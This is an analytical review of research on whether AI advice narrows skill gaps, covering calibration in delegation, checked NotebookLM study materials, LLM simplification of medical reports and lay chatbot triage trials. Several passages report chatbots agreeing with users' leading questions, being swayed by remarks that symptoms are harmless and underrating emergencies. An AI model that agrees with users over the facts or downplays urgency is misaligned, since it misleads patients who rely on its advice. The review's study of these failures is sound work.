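The least able participants also tended to be the worst calibrated, which limited how much the AI could help them. Caplin and colleagues measured inequality as the gap between participants at the 75th and 25th percentiles. The AI cut this gap by 34%, and they calculate that it would have cut it by 61% if everyone had been perfectly calibrated. The 61% figure comes from a statistical model rather than from improving participants' calibration, so it shows what might be possible, not what training would achieve.

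Guessing ages is also unusual because it needs no special knowledge, and the participants had accurate information about how good the AI was. Real users often have to estimate that themselves. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which workers who overrate the AI hand over too much work, and those who underrate it miss out on gains. A user therefore needs a good idea of the AI's ability as well as their own.

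Martin (2026), one of Caplin's co-authors, has since looked for the same pattern among professionals. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* uses data on 227 radiologists who read chest X-rays with and without AI predictions. To guard against regression to the mean, it measures each radiologist's ability and calibration on other patients' X-rays.

The pattern was similar but very small. Average accuracy rose from 90.1% to 90.6% with AI. Among radiologists of equal ability, those one standard deviation (SD) better calibrated gained about half a point more. Among equally well-calibrated radiologists, those one SD higher in ability gained about 0.7 points less. The calibration result is also fragile, since it could be due to chance in several of the smaller groups that Martin examined separately.

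Calibration may be quicker to teach than medicine or accounting. Caplin and colleagues cite several training programmes that improved it, some in less than an hour. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) reports an experiment in which participants who had help calibrating their self-confidence did better with AI than on their own, and better than the AI alone, which was right 75% of the time. Participants without this help did not beat the AI. But those who had help also gave better answers before seeing any advice, so it isn't clear how much they gained from using the advice more wisely.

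### When someone else does the checking

An expert can also check the advice before novices see it. Suppose the expert in the example screens the answers of an AI that is right half the time and releases only the ones they accept. They would let through 95% of the correct answers and 10% of the wrong ones, so a novice who accepts every released answer would be right about 90% of the time instead of 50%. But the expert would hold back almost half of the answers, and someone would have to replace them.

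Dang and Nguyen use the term "judgement burden" for the knowledge and effort it takes to tell usable AI output from unusable output. They argue that this burden is heaviest for people who know least, and that moving it to a tutor should help the weakest students most.

A British economics course has two halves, microeconomics and macroeconomics, and one exam with 50 marks for each. In 2024/25 the macroeconomics lecturer used Google's NotebookLM, which works from uploaded documents, to turn slides and readings into short podcasts, answers to common questions and study guides with quizzes. A graduate teaching assistant compared everything with the course documents and corrected or regenerated whatever was vague or off the syllabus. Students then received the materials, labelled as checked by the teaching assistant. The microeconomics half had nothing similar, and neither half had such materials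 the year before.

| | Microeconomics (no materials) | Macroeconomics (checked materials in 2024/25) |
|---|---|---|
| Average mark, 2023/24 | 35.87 | 34.12 |
| Average mark, 2024/25 | 34.26 | 34.85 |
| Marks below 30, 2023/24 | 7.1% | 23.5% |
| Marks below 30, 2024/25 | 18.8% | 10.6% |

The average gain of 2.34 marks is the 0.73 rise in macroeconomics plus the 1.61 fall in microeconomics. The rise alone could be due to chance, so the materials may have protected students from a bad year rather than improved their marks. By the same method, the share of marks below 30 fell by 24.7 percentage points. A mark of 30 is the threshold for an upper-second-class degree, which many British employers require.

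A student at the 10th percentile of the class gained an estimated 11 marks, while estimated gains were close to zero for roughly the top two-thirds. The materials covered definitions and standard models, which the strongest students probably knew already.

The average gain depends heavily on a few students. Without the eight lowest macroeconomics scorers from the earlier year, it falls to 1.41 marks and could be due to chance. The drop in marks below 30 holds up much better, at about 20 points. But nearly half of the original 24.7 points came from microeconomics marks getting worse, possibly because students spent their revision time on the half with the new podcasts. Dang and Nguyen point out that students' marks in the two halves became more closely related, not less, though this could also be due to chance.

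The study also can't separate the effect of the checking from the effect of the materials themselves. Weaker students might have gained as much from podcasts that nobody had checked, or from ones that a person had written. Dang and Nguyen suggest giving some students checked materials and others the same materials unchecked, which would test their theory directly.

Producing and checking a week's materials took only about half an hour, or two and a half hours over the five weeks, and it would take no longer for a class of 300. Students seem to have trusted the person rather than the label. "I don't trust an AI. But I do trust my GTA," one said, meaning the teaching assistant. That trust could become a problem if a university produced far more material and its staff checked it less carefully, because students would see the same label.

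Checking in advance works when many people need the same answers. A tutor can check one guide to inflation for 85 students, but nobody can check a chatbot's reply in advance when only one person will ever ask the question.

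## Whether AI makes medical text easier for people with low health literacy

People need to understand medical advice before they can follow or check it. Doctors write discharge letters and scan reports mainly for other doctors, but patients in the United States and Britain can now read many of these documents online. An LLM can rewrite one in plain language within seconds.

Simplifying medical text ought to be a task where AI narrows the gap between strong and weak readers. The facts are already in the document, so patients don't have to draw them out with questions, and those who struggle most with the original seem to have the most to gain. But the rewritten text may still be too hard for the weakest readers, and so mainly help people who already read fairly well.

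### How researchers test health literacy

Health literacy is the ability to find, understand and use health information to make decisions. The Short Test of Functional Health Literacy in Adults (S-TOFHLA) measures the reading part by asking people to choose the right word for each of 36 gaps in health-care passages. In *Psychological Impact of AI-Simplified Brain MRI Reports*, Alarifi, Luo and colleagues (2026) classed scores of 0–16 as inadequate, 17–22 as marginal and 23–36 as adequate.

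Other researchers have people rate how easy or difficult they find tasks such as understanding medical advice, as in the European Health Literacy Survey questionnaire. This is quicker, but a poor reader who doesn't notice their own mistakes can score well.

People's ratings of their own health literacy can also change within days. In *Evaluating the impact of easy-to-understand patient letters after discharge*, Riemenschneider, Rettich and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 738 heart patients in Dresden to get either the usual discharge letter alone or a plain-language letter as well. Software assembled the plain letters from prewritten passages, without an LLM. Patients who got one then rated their health literacy at 11.3 out of 16 on average, against 10.5 for the others. Researchers testing whether a text helps people with low self-rated literacy more than others therefore have to collect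 the ratings before anyone reads it.

Low health literacy is common, though estimates depend on the measure. Riemenschneider and colleagues report that more than half of German adults have considerable difficulty with health information. Alabed, Anderson and colleagues (2026) report in *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports* that 40% of British adults struggle with health content. In the United States, up to a third of adults have limited health literacy, according to *Evaluating the Accuracy, Readability, and Consistency of Artificial Intelligence Models*.

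People with low health literacy tend to have worse health. *Comprehension of an artificial intelligence-generated discharge letter versus a traditional discharge letter* (Bert, Rosset and colleagues, 2026) cites research that links misunderstood discharge instructions to medication errors, emergency visits and readmissions. For example, a patient who doesn't realize that a new tablet replaces an old one may take both. But people with low health literacy also tend to have less schooling and money, which harms their health in other ways, so clearer letters might improve health less than the link between health literacy and health suggests.

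### Three measures that can disagree

Studies assess AI-simplified text with readability formulas, readers' ratings of how easy it is, or comprehension questions, and only the questions test whether readers understood it.

The best-known formula is the Flesch–Kincaid grade level:

Grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

The US National Institutes of Health and the American Medical Association recommend that patient materials be written at or below an American sixth-grade reading level, roughly that of an 11- or 12-year-old, according to *Automated Approaches of Text Simplification of Patient Education Materials*.

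The formula does not account for what words mean. "The stent is patent" means that the tube holding an artery open is not blocked. It has four words and five syllables, so it gets a grade of 0.7, which implies that a first-grader could understand it. "Your stent is still open and blood is getting through" is far clearer to most patients, but it gets a grade of 2.5 because it is longer. Researchers still often rely on such formulas because testing people is slow and expensive, as *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) notes.

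Bert and colleagues found that readers understood an Italian discharge letter much better after GPT-4 rewrote it. Readers' median score on questions about the letter was 4 out of 5, compared with 2 for the original. An Italian readability formula rated the two versions almost the same (48.6 and 49.9). Bert and colleagues suspect that the formula did not capture the new letter's better organization.

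Readers' ratings can mislead too. Alabed and colleagues combined 38 studies of AI-simplified radiology reports. Lay readers rated their understanding at 4.04 out of 5 for the simplified reports and 2.16 for the originals, and the reading level fell by five or six grades. But these ratings measure how well people felt they understood. In *Large Language Model–Based Simplification of Digital Therapeutics Explanations* (Seo, Yook and colleagues, 2026), 1,000 Korean adults likewise felt they understood simplified texts better, but the study did not test what they had learned. The simplified texts also had clearer paragraphs and emphasis than the plain-text originals, so the layout may explain part of the difference.

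*ReLay* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which readers rated AI-written summaries about as highly as human-written ones but understood them less well. This matters because a patient who wrongly thinks they have understood a letter has no reason to phone the doctor about it.

### What readers understood

In the largest trial, run by Google, Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 4,563 people to read original texts, versions simplified by Gemini, or both, and to answer multiple-choice questions (*LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*). The 31 texts covered six subjects, including medical research, law and finance. Stephan, Schumacher and colleagues (2026) ran a similar trial with 576 patients at a hospital in Mainz, Germany, using five kinds of medical document (*Improving patient communication and understanding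 of medical reports through text simplification*).

| Texts | Readers | Score with original | Score with AI version | Gain by health literacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six subjects (Google) | 4,563 | 44.3% | 48.2% | Literacy not measured |
| Five hospital documents (Mainz) | 576 | 62.2% | 82.2% | Literacy not measured |
| Brain-scan report | 803 | 5.61 of 7 | 5.78 of 7 | Literacy measured, gains not compared |
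| Discharge letter, general public | 341 | 2 of 5 (median) | 4 of 5 (median) | Literacy measured, gains not compared |
| Discharge letter, healthcare students | 791 | 3 of 6 (median) | 4 of 6 (median) | Literacy measured, gains not compared |

The average gain in Google's study was 3.9 percentage points, but gains varied widely by subject. Scores rose by 14.6 points on medical research papers, 5.5 on finance and 3.5 on legal documents. In the medical question that improved most, the share of right answers rose by 38 points. The original text described "emphysematous destruction of lung parenchyma", and the new version explained that emphysema damages the air sacs in the lungs. Readers' confidence, by contrast, rose in most subjects, and Guidroz and colleagues conclude that it is a poor substitute for testing comprehension.

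In Mainz, scores rose by 27 points for both discharge summaries and MRI reports. They rose by only 10 points for pathology reports, a gain that could be due to chance. The gain may have been smaller because pathology reports use diagnostic categories that are hard to put into everyday words. About a quarter of the patients did not finish the questions. If they were the weaker readers, the trial provides little evidence about the people who most need help.

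The brain-scan trial found a much smaller effect, about 0.12 SD. If simplification made no difference, a gap between averages at least this large would arise by chance about 9% of the time. The researchers' own test, which compares ranks instead of averages, gave a probability below 1%. Readers of the original text already scored 80%, so they had little room to improve.

Bert and colleagues assigned the two versions of the letter by whether a person's age was odd or even, not at random. That is unlikely to have distorted the results much, but about a quarter of the general-public group did not finish the questions. The letter was also invented, so nobody was reading about their own illness.

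Simplified text can also contain errors. Alabed and colleagues found errors in 7.2% of simplified radiology reports and clinically significant errors in 0.9%, though the second figure comes from only two studies. Most of the reviewed studies used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and clinicians rated GPT-4 as more accurate, so newer models probably make fewer mistakes.

### Whether weaker readers gained more

Simplifying a medical text can narrow the gap between some readers and widen it between others. Suppose three people who read at grades 4, 9 and 14 get a report written at grade 13. Only the strongest reader can follow it. If an LLM rewrites it at grade 8, the middle reader can follow it too, but the weakest still can't and now trails both. A grade 4 version would close both gaps. Grade levels only roughly predict what real readers can follow, but Alabed and colleagues found that simplified CT reports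 averaged grade 7.3, down from 13.4, which would still be too hard for some of the people who most need help.

Bert and colleagues come closest to testing this. Some people in their general-public group worked or studied in health care, or had done so in the past:

| Readers | Median with original letter | Median with AI letter | Estimated gain after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No health-care background | 1 of 5 | 3.5 of 5 | 1.67 points |
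| Health-care background | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0.46 points |

The gap between the medians shrank from 2 points to 0.5, and people with no background who read the AI letter did about as well as health-care workers who read the original. Most of the health-care workers who read the AI letter scored 4 or less, so the maximum score of 5 doesn't explain the narrowing. This fits the levelling view, although Bert and colleagues estimated the two gains separately and didn't report a test of whether they differ.

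However, a health-care background reflects knowledge of the subject rather than health literacy. People with sufficient health literacy understood more than people with inadequate health literacy, whichever letter they read. Bert and colleagues did not test whether the AI letter changed that gap.

Their results for schooling hint at the opposite pattern. Education made no clear difference among people who read the original letter, but among those who read the AI letter, graduates did better than people who had not gone beyond middle school. This would fit the three-reader example if the original was too hard for almost everyone without medical training. The evidence is weak, though, because Bert and colleagues did not test this difference between the two letters either.

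Alarifi and colleagues gave everyone the S-TOFHLA, a health literacy test, but did not report the gain for each literacy band. Only 75 people scored in the inadequate band, so an estimate of their gain would have had a margin of error of about ±0.6 points, more than three times the overall gain of 0.17. It is also odd that 73% of participants scored below adequate when about 92% had a degree. They were online workers paid 25 cents each for the survey, and some may have rushed, in which case the test partly measured effort.

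Google's trial recorded participants' education but did not report gains separately for each education level. Participants gained most on the questions that few people had answered correctly with the original text. Regression to the mean could explain a little of that, and a gain on hard questions does not show that weak readers gained. The trial also excluded people who did not use English as their main language, and about 86% of participants were very or extremely confident in understanding complex English.

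Weak readers are missing from trials for other reasons too. Chan and colleagues tested personalized summaries of medical research on people with no medical training, and 50 of the 128 they invited completed every stage. All 50 answered a question about risk correctly, so it's unlikely that many had very low literacy. They understood more from AI summaries based on their own questions than from summaries written by experts. But everyone read the expert summaries first, and asking the AI questions gave them more time with the topic.

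Plain-language letters help only the patients who read them, and in Dresden the patients who needed them least were somewhat more likely to say they had read them in detail. All the highly educated patients who got a letter said they had done so, compared with 86% of the least educated.

An earlier review, *Artificial Intelligence Techniques and Health Literacy* (Abeo, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025), found the same lack of evidence. It found 18 studies published from 2014 to April 2024, of which only five involved participants, with 28 to 109 people each. Just one measured individual health literacy. Later trials are much larger, but none described here compared the gains of people with low and high health literacy.

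### What chatbots write when nobody asks for plain language

In most of these trials, researchers gave people a finished text. Someone using a chatbot at home has to get a readable answer from it themselves, and chatbots' usual answers are not easy to read.

On 27 July 2026, Chen, Zhao and colleagues put 17 questions about primary aldosteronism, a hormone disorder that raises blood pressure, to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity (*Quality and Readability of Four AI Chatbots Answering Search-Derived Patient Questions*, 2026). The median Flesch–Kincaid grade of each chatbot's answers was between 13.3 and 15.3, which is university level.

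For *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, Ying, Zeng and colleagues (2026) entered 11 common searches about a wrist injury into the same four services. The median reading grade levels ranged from 8.1 to 11.2, and all 44 answers were above sixth grade. Eight answers contained inaccurate or misleading statements, but the reviewers judged none of the advice potentially harmful.

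Like any study that relies on readability formulas, these audits can show that the answers used long words and sentences, but not whether patients understood them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that unavoidable medical terms raise the reading grade even when the chatbot explains them. For example, "aldosteronism" raises the grade every time it appears, including in the sentence that defines it.

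Chatbots can simplify their explanations for less educated patients. In *The Biased Oracle* (2025), Claude explained diagnoses at about a grade 6.8 reading level when the researchers described the patient as having a high-school education or less. Developers can also design tools to use simpler language. *Medical Knowledge Simplification for Patients in the Era of LLMs* (2026) describes a system that cut the reading grade of text about diabetes by 40–58% compared with an ordinary LLM.

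Without such a tool, users have to know that they can ask for a simpler answer, and ask again if it is still too hard. This is part of eliciting, and people with low health literacy may be less likely to do it. In the trials, the researchers had already done much of this work. Google refined its instructions to Gemini over 824 rounds, and the Mainz team generated ten versions of each document and chose one that left nothing out. Alarifi and colleagues instead used a request that a patient might type, "Can you explain this radiology report in simple terms?" Their trial had the smallest gain, although its readers also had the least room to improve.

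## Whether the public gets the right medical answer from a chatbot

A patient who asks an LLM to simplify a scan report already has the facts on paper. Someone with a new pain in the side has to work out which facts matter, describe them and then judge the reply. On the levelling view, a chatbot with a doctor's knowledge should help this person a great deal, while on the expertise view it will mostly help people who would have known what to mention anyway.

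### Ten scenarios and three chatbots

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested chatbots with 1,298 British adults between August and October 2024. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and revised them until they agreed on the right response to each. Every scenario included irrelevant details, so participants had to pick out what mattered, as a patient would.

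Participants answered two questions as if they had the symptoms themselves. They chose one of five responses, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, had listed the relevant conditions for each scenario. A participant's answer to the second question counted as correct if it included at least one condition from the doctors' list.

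The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group produced 600 answers. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models to test how well the models did without a user.

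| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition: model alone | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Mentioned a relevant condition: model talking to a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Named a relevant condition: user's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Chose the right response: model alone | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Chose the right response: user's final answer | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

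People with a chatbot were less likely to name a relevant condition than the control group, who had no chatbot. The control group's odds were 1.76 times as high, which implies that at most about 48% of its answers included a relevant condition. The control group was also more likely to name the serious conditions that doctors call red flags.

The four groups were about equally good at choosing how to respond. Only 43% of all choices were right, compared with 20% expected from random guessing, and people in every group tended to underestimate how serious the situation was. Even so, GPT-4o users were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend LLMs to friends and family for medical purposes.

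### What users left out

On their own, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average. The figure was about 26 points lower when they talked to users, and at least another 34 points lower in the users' final answers.

To explain the first loss, Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16, the user's first message gave only part of the information the chatbot needed. Seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the chatbot asked. One person given the gallstones scenario never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. All three details point towards gallstones, but a person has to know something about gallstones to realize that.

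Two GPT-4o users with the brain-bleed scenario described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The chatbot told one of them to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as an example of inconsistent advice, but only the second user said the headache had come on suddenly, the detail that makes doctors suspect a bleed. A doctor would have asked the first user whether the headache had started suddenly.

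*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) offers a reason why the chatbot did not ask for missing information. Models are trained to continue text and to give answers that people like, and neither kind of training teaches them to notice what is missing. In the paper's words, the model "did not have the objective to ask".

The same problem appears outside the laboratory. *What's Up, Doc?* (Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues, 2025) collected 11,000 real conversations in which people asked chatbots about their health. Users sent about 25,000 messages, or just over two per conversation, which leaves little room for follow-up questions. Some gave incomplete information, and some asked leading questions, which can induce a chatbot to agree with what the user already believes. Several of Bean's participants also asked leading questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?"

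The chatbots also made mistakes. In two of the 30 conversations, a chatbot gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the user supplied more detail. In two others, the chatbot focused on a single word that had little to do with the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". One chatbot gave a British participant part of an American phone number and then the Australian emergency number.

### Which suggestions people kept

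The second loss is larger. In conversations where the chatbot mentioned a relevant condition, users included it in their final answer at most about half the time. That upper limit assumes that every correct final answer came from one of these conversations.

The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were on the doctors' list. Users gave an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, and 38.7% of these were on the list, so they were only slightly better than chance at telling the chatbots' good suggestions from bad ones. When asked to justify their choice, one user said that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

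If participants had copied down every condition the chatbot suggested, they would have been correct 66–73% of the time, much more often than they were and well above the control group's rate. This matches the accept-or-reject arithmetic, in which a novice does well by following an AI that is usually right. But the result partly reflects a generous scoring rule, which counted an answer as correct if it included one relevant condition. A real patient left with two or three possible illnesses, most of them wrong, still has to decide what to do.

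Some users questioned the chatbot's answers. One person with the kidney-stone scenario noticed that it had misread the symptoms and steered it back to the right answer. Another held back some information and used it afterwards to test the chatbot's suggestions, which is a sensible way for a novice to check advice.

The control group may have done better because they could read NHS web pages that medical staff had already checked, as the teaching assistant had checked the study guides in the British economics course. Bean and colleagues did not test this explanation. They also chose common conditions that many people already recognize, so search might do less well with a rare disease.

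### How far to trust the 94.9%

In heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*, Ute Schmid of the University of Bamberg calls the comparison with the models alone "somewhat misleading", because people with expertise probably wrote those queries. Her objection is fair, because the models, when tested alone, received a summary written by doctors that contained every fact they needed. Patients at home have no such summary, so 94.9% is an upper limit rather than a realistic target.

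The scoring rule may also overstate the models' performance. A longer list is more likely to include a relevant condition, and a model answering alone may well list more than the average of 1.33 conditions that users gave.

Neither objection affects the comparison between people with a chatbot and people without one, which matters most to a patient deciding where to look. That comparison has a different weakness, because the participants were only pretending to be patients. Real patients can feel where the pain is and may answer questions about it better than someone reading a scenario. But they are also frightened and have no written description to consult, which could make them do worse. It is hard to say which difference matters more.

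Developers who rely on their usual tests could easily miss this problem. Bean and colleagues found that the models did better on medical exam questions about a condition than their users did on the matching scenario, sometimes scoring above 80% where users scored below 20%. When the researchers replaced the participants with GPT-4o playing a patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and their results did not predict which scenarios real people would find difficult.

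### Deciding how urgently to get help

The chatbots' own ability limited users more in choosing a response than in naming a condition. On their own, the models chose the right response only 56.3% of the time on average, and Llama 3 was not significantly better than the people using it. Clearer communication could have raised users' scores by perhaps 12 points for choosing a response, compared with 60 for naming a condition.

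In March 2024, researchers in Berlin ran a trial in which participants read advice on a screen instead of talking to a chatbot. They gave each of 600 Germans without medical training one of 27 symptom descriptions written by real patients. Participants chose between emergency care, seeing a doctor and looking after themselves. They then read advice on the case from either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom-checker app, and chose again.

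| | Right before advice | Right after advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ada | 53.2% | 64.5% |
| ChatGPT | 54.8% | 54.2% |

The researchers gave ChatGPT the full description, so incomplete messages cannot explain why it didn't help. Either its advice was no better than people's own judgment, or people did not follow it when it was better. Interviews with 24 other people suggest that trust played some part. The interviewees tended to think Ada's information was reliable because the app was an approved medical device, and they were unsure where ChatGPT's information came from. People who already felt certain often kept their first answer regardless of the advice.

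The Berlin researchers chose Ada because it had been one of the best symptom checkers in earlier tests, so their result doesn't show that symptom checkers in general beat LLMs. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (2025), a review of 19 studies, found that the accuracy of such apps at judging urgency ranged from 11.5% to about 90%. A patient who picks one from an app store may get an accurate app or an inaccurate one.

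Specialized chatbots have also misjudged how urgent cases are. *ChatGPT Health*, by Dennstädt, describes a test of the health service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. Doctors wrote 60 cases, and researchers varied the details to produce 960 queries. ChatGPT Health agreed with the doctors on 93% of routine cases. But it rated 51.6% of emergencies as less urgent than they were, and recommended a doctor's visit for almost 65% of the cases that people could safely have watched at home.

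The chatbot's advice was also easy to sway. In borderline cases, a remark that friends thought the symptoms were nothing to worry about made the odds of a less urgent recommendation nearly 12 times as high. The researchers wrote all the queries themselves, so the test does not show how real users would fare. But patients often mention what their family thinks, and those who don't know this can change the answer have no reason to leave it out.

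### Whether medical training makes the difference

Medical students have gained far more from an LLM than Bean's participants did. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 68 students at the University of Marburg to diagnose three written cases with or without ChatGPT-4o. Both groups could also use websites and books. Students with ChatGPT put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for students without it and 71.6% for ChatGPT alone.

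ChatGPT's first suggestion was correct in 73 of 102 attempts, and the students rejected it and answered incorrectly in only 8 of those. They therefore kept about 89% of the correct suggestions, while Bean's participants kept at most about half. The students' overall score implies that they also answered correctly in 14 of the 29 attempts in which ChatGPT's first suggestion was wrong.

The two trials differed in several ways besides the participants' medical knowledge, and most of these differences favoured the students. The results therefore don't establish that a person needs some medical knowledge to use a medical chatbot.

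The students had to enter the whole case with a set prompt, and staff made them do it again if they left anything out, so they did not have to decide what to tell ChatGPT. This removed the first loss in Bean's trial. The prompt also asked for five diagnoses, each with an estimated likelihood and a short explanation, so the students could see at once which one ChatGPT rated most likely, whereas Bean's participants had to pick that out of an ordinary conversation. The students had also already tried each case without ChatGPT, so they could compare its suggestions with their own answer.

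The cases also differed in covering rheumatic and immune diseases, which medical students learn relatively little about, so unaided students had a lot of room to improve. None of the control group diagnosed the first case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, while 85.3% of the students with ChatGPT did. The cases came from a public teaching website, so they may have been in ChatGPT's training data. Bean and colleagues wrote new scenarios to avoid this.

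The second case shows how much the students relied on ChatGPT. The patient was a 20-year-old woman with rheumatoid arthritis, which 73.5% of the students in the ChatGPT group recognized before they used the chatbot. ChatGPT usually suggested the juvenile form instead, and afterwards only 52.9% of the group had the right answer, slightly fewer than in the control group. Two students avoided the mistake by asking ChatGPT about the age limit for the juvenile form, a question that someone without medical training would be unlikely to think of.

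Without ChatGPT, the more confident students were, the more often they were right. After using it, they were more confident, but their confidence was no longer clearly related to whether they were right.

The trial suggests that medical knowledge helps people judge a chatbot's suggestions, but it can't show that knowledge explains the gap between the students and the public. More training doesn't reliably bring more benefit, since American doctors gained little, if anything, from GPT-4. To separate how well people describe a case from how well they judge the chatbot's answers, researchers would have to give students and members of the public the same cases, and let half of each group chat freely while staff entered the full case for the other half. If the public did nearly as well as the students when staff entered the case, most of the gap would come from what people tell the chatbot.

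### Chatbots that ask the questions

A chatbot could ask patients for details they don't know to mention. *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* (2026), from the American Academy of Family Physicians, argues that chatbots for patients must get much better at this.

Google researchers tested the idea on a large scale. Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026), in *SymptomAI*, describe a trial in which 13,917 Americans discussed their own symptoms with a chatbot in the Fitbit app between June 2025 and April 2026. Chance assigned each person to one of five versions, all built on Google's Gemini models:

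- A plain version let the user lead the conversation, as an ordinary chatbot does.
- Two versions asked the standard questions that doctors learn to ask, such as when the symptoms began and what makes them worse.
- Two versions had to ask questions but could choose which ones.

At the end, the chatbot listed possible diagnoses. The researchers checked whether the first five included the diagnosis that the user reported getting from a health professional, either before the conversation or in the two weeks after it. The versions with standard questions included it 77.5% of the time and those that chose their own questions 72.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. On average, the four versions that asked questions were about 28% more accurate than the plain one.

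Three family doctors also worked on 517 of the conversations. Two of them read each transcript with the chatbot's diagnoses removed and wrote their own lists of diagnoses. The third judged all the lists without knowing who had written them. The chatbot's lists were more accurate than the doctors', though the comparison is a little unfair to the doctors because they could not ask questions.

This is good evidence that a chatbot can reduce the first loss in Bean's trial by asking questions. It provides no evidence about the second loss, because Breda and colleagues measured what the chatbot listed, not what the user concluded. Bean's chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in 66–73% of conversations, not far below SymptomAI's figures, yet their users still did worse than the control group. The two sets of figures are only roughly comparable because the illnesses and the scoring were different.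 A list of five candidates could even increase the second loss for users who cannot tell which is most likely.

The results may also overstate how well the chatbot performs. Only 1,228 of the 13,917 users reported a usable diagnosis. Some of them had already seen a doctor before using the chatbot, and a person who knows they have a kidney stone will probably describe it better than someone who doesn't.

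Another Google trial was designed to avoid the second loss by leaving the diagnosis to a doctor. Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, gave 802 Americans with an upcoming appointment one of two kinds of chatbot, both running on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The control chatbot had only brief instructions. The other asked about the patient's situation, explained what to expect, suggested questions for the doctor and wrote a summary to take along.

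| | Control chatbot | Structured chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who felt prepared | 57.0% | 73.8% |
| Patients confident about what to ask | 67.1% | 81.4% |
| Conversations that clinicians rated comprehensive | 50.6% | 67.2% |
| Conversations that clinicians rated medically safe | 96.4% | 93.7% |

Only the difference in safety could be due to chance. Since the underlying model was the same, the gains came from the structure of the conversation. In effect, the developers had done in advance some of the work a knowledgeable patient does, such as deciding which questions to raise.

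It is unclear whether this helped at the appointment. Only 59 people reported back after seeing a clinician, and the two groups did not differ significantly in whether they raised the topics they had prepared. Patients' ratings were not significantly related to clinicians' ratings of the same conversations, so patients' feeling of being helped is a poor guide to quality here, as it was with simplified medical reports. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether either chatbot was better than a handwritten list of questions.

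Bean's main comparison, between a search engine and a chatbot, needs repeating with newer models. Veeva's *the diagnostic and triage capacity of laypeople large language model collaboration* describes a randomized trial of this kind in China, where members of the public diagnose common illnesses with either the LLM DeepSeek or a search engine. The trial will also compare these participants with DeepSeek alone and with doctors.

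### Whether less educated people lose more

These trials compare members of the public with one another, with a model alone or with doctors. To find out whether chatbots widen gaps among the public, researchers would have to split the results by education or health literacy.

Bean and colleagues collected much of the information needed to test whether chatbots hurt people with less education more, but they do not address that question in the article's main text. They asked participants about their education, fluency in English, medical expertise and experience with LLMs. In the supplement, they describe their tests of these traits as tests of confounding, meaning whether differences in background could distort the comparison between groups. The researchers have published their data, so others could look into the question, though 1,298 people may be too few to show a change in the gap.

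The Google trials provide less evidence about the effect of education. Breda and colleagues had no information on education for their Fitbit users, but they did collect it for a second sample of 1,509 people from the general population, who described their symptoms in a structured survey. The chatbot's accuracy was 72.6% in this sample, compared with 77.7% in the main trial, which suggests that its diagnoses don't depend on the user owning a Fitbit. But the survey asked everyone the same questions, which hides any difference in how well people explain themselves, and only 27 of the 1,509 had not finished high school. Tan and colleagues did not record education. They acknowledge that their participants probably knew more about health and technology than most patients, and recommend that future trials collect data on schooling, income and first language.

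Older research doesn't answer this question for LLMs. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, included only four studies, all of apps that follow fixed rules rather than LLMs.

For the trial in *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues (2025) recruited Australian adults who had used ChatGPT and had not been to university. A short animation about asking ChatGPT health questions left people less inclined to use it in risky situations than a set of images did (2.42 against 2.69 on a five-point scale). The researchers measured what people intended to do, not whether they got better answers. People who stop asking a chatbot about chest pain are probably safer if they call a doctor instead, but may not be if they do nothing.

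## Who uses AI advice, what it replaces and whether the answers are equal

In a trial, researchers decide who gets the AI and what the other participants get instead, but in everyday life people choose for themselves. One person with a sore chest asks a chatbot because they have no doctor to ring and would otherwise wait. Another asks it instead of ringing a doctor who would have called back within the hour. If both get the same reply, the first person may gain a great deal while the second may lose.

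The effect on a whole group of people is therefore a product:

Group's change = share who use AI × average gain per user over what those users would otherwise have done

### From a trial result to a whole group

Suppose there are two groups, L with little education and H with a lot. The gain from AI advice is the increase in a user's chance of making the right decision, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Share using AI | Instead of | Gain per user | Group's gain |
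|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group H | 45% | a professional | 0.04 | 0.018 |
| Group L | 30% | no advice | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| Group L, with poorer answers | 30% | no advice | 0.02 | 0.006 |

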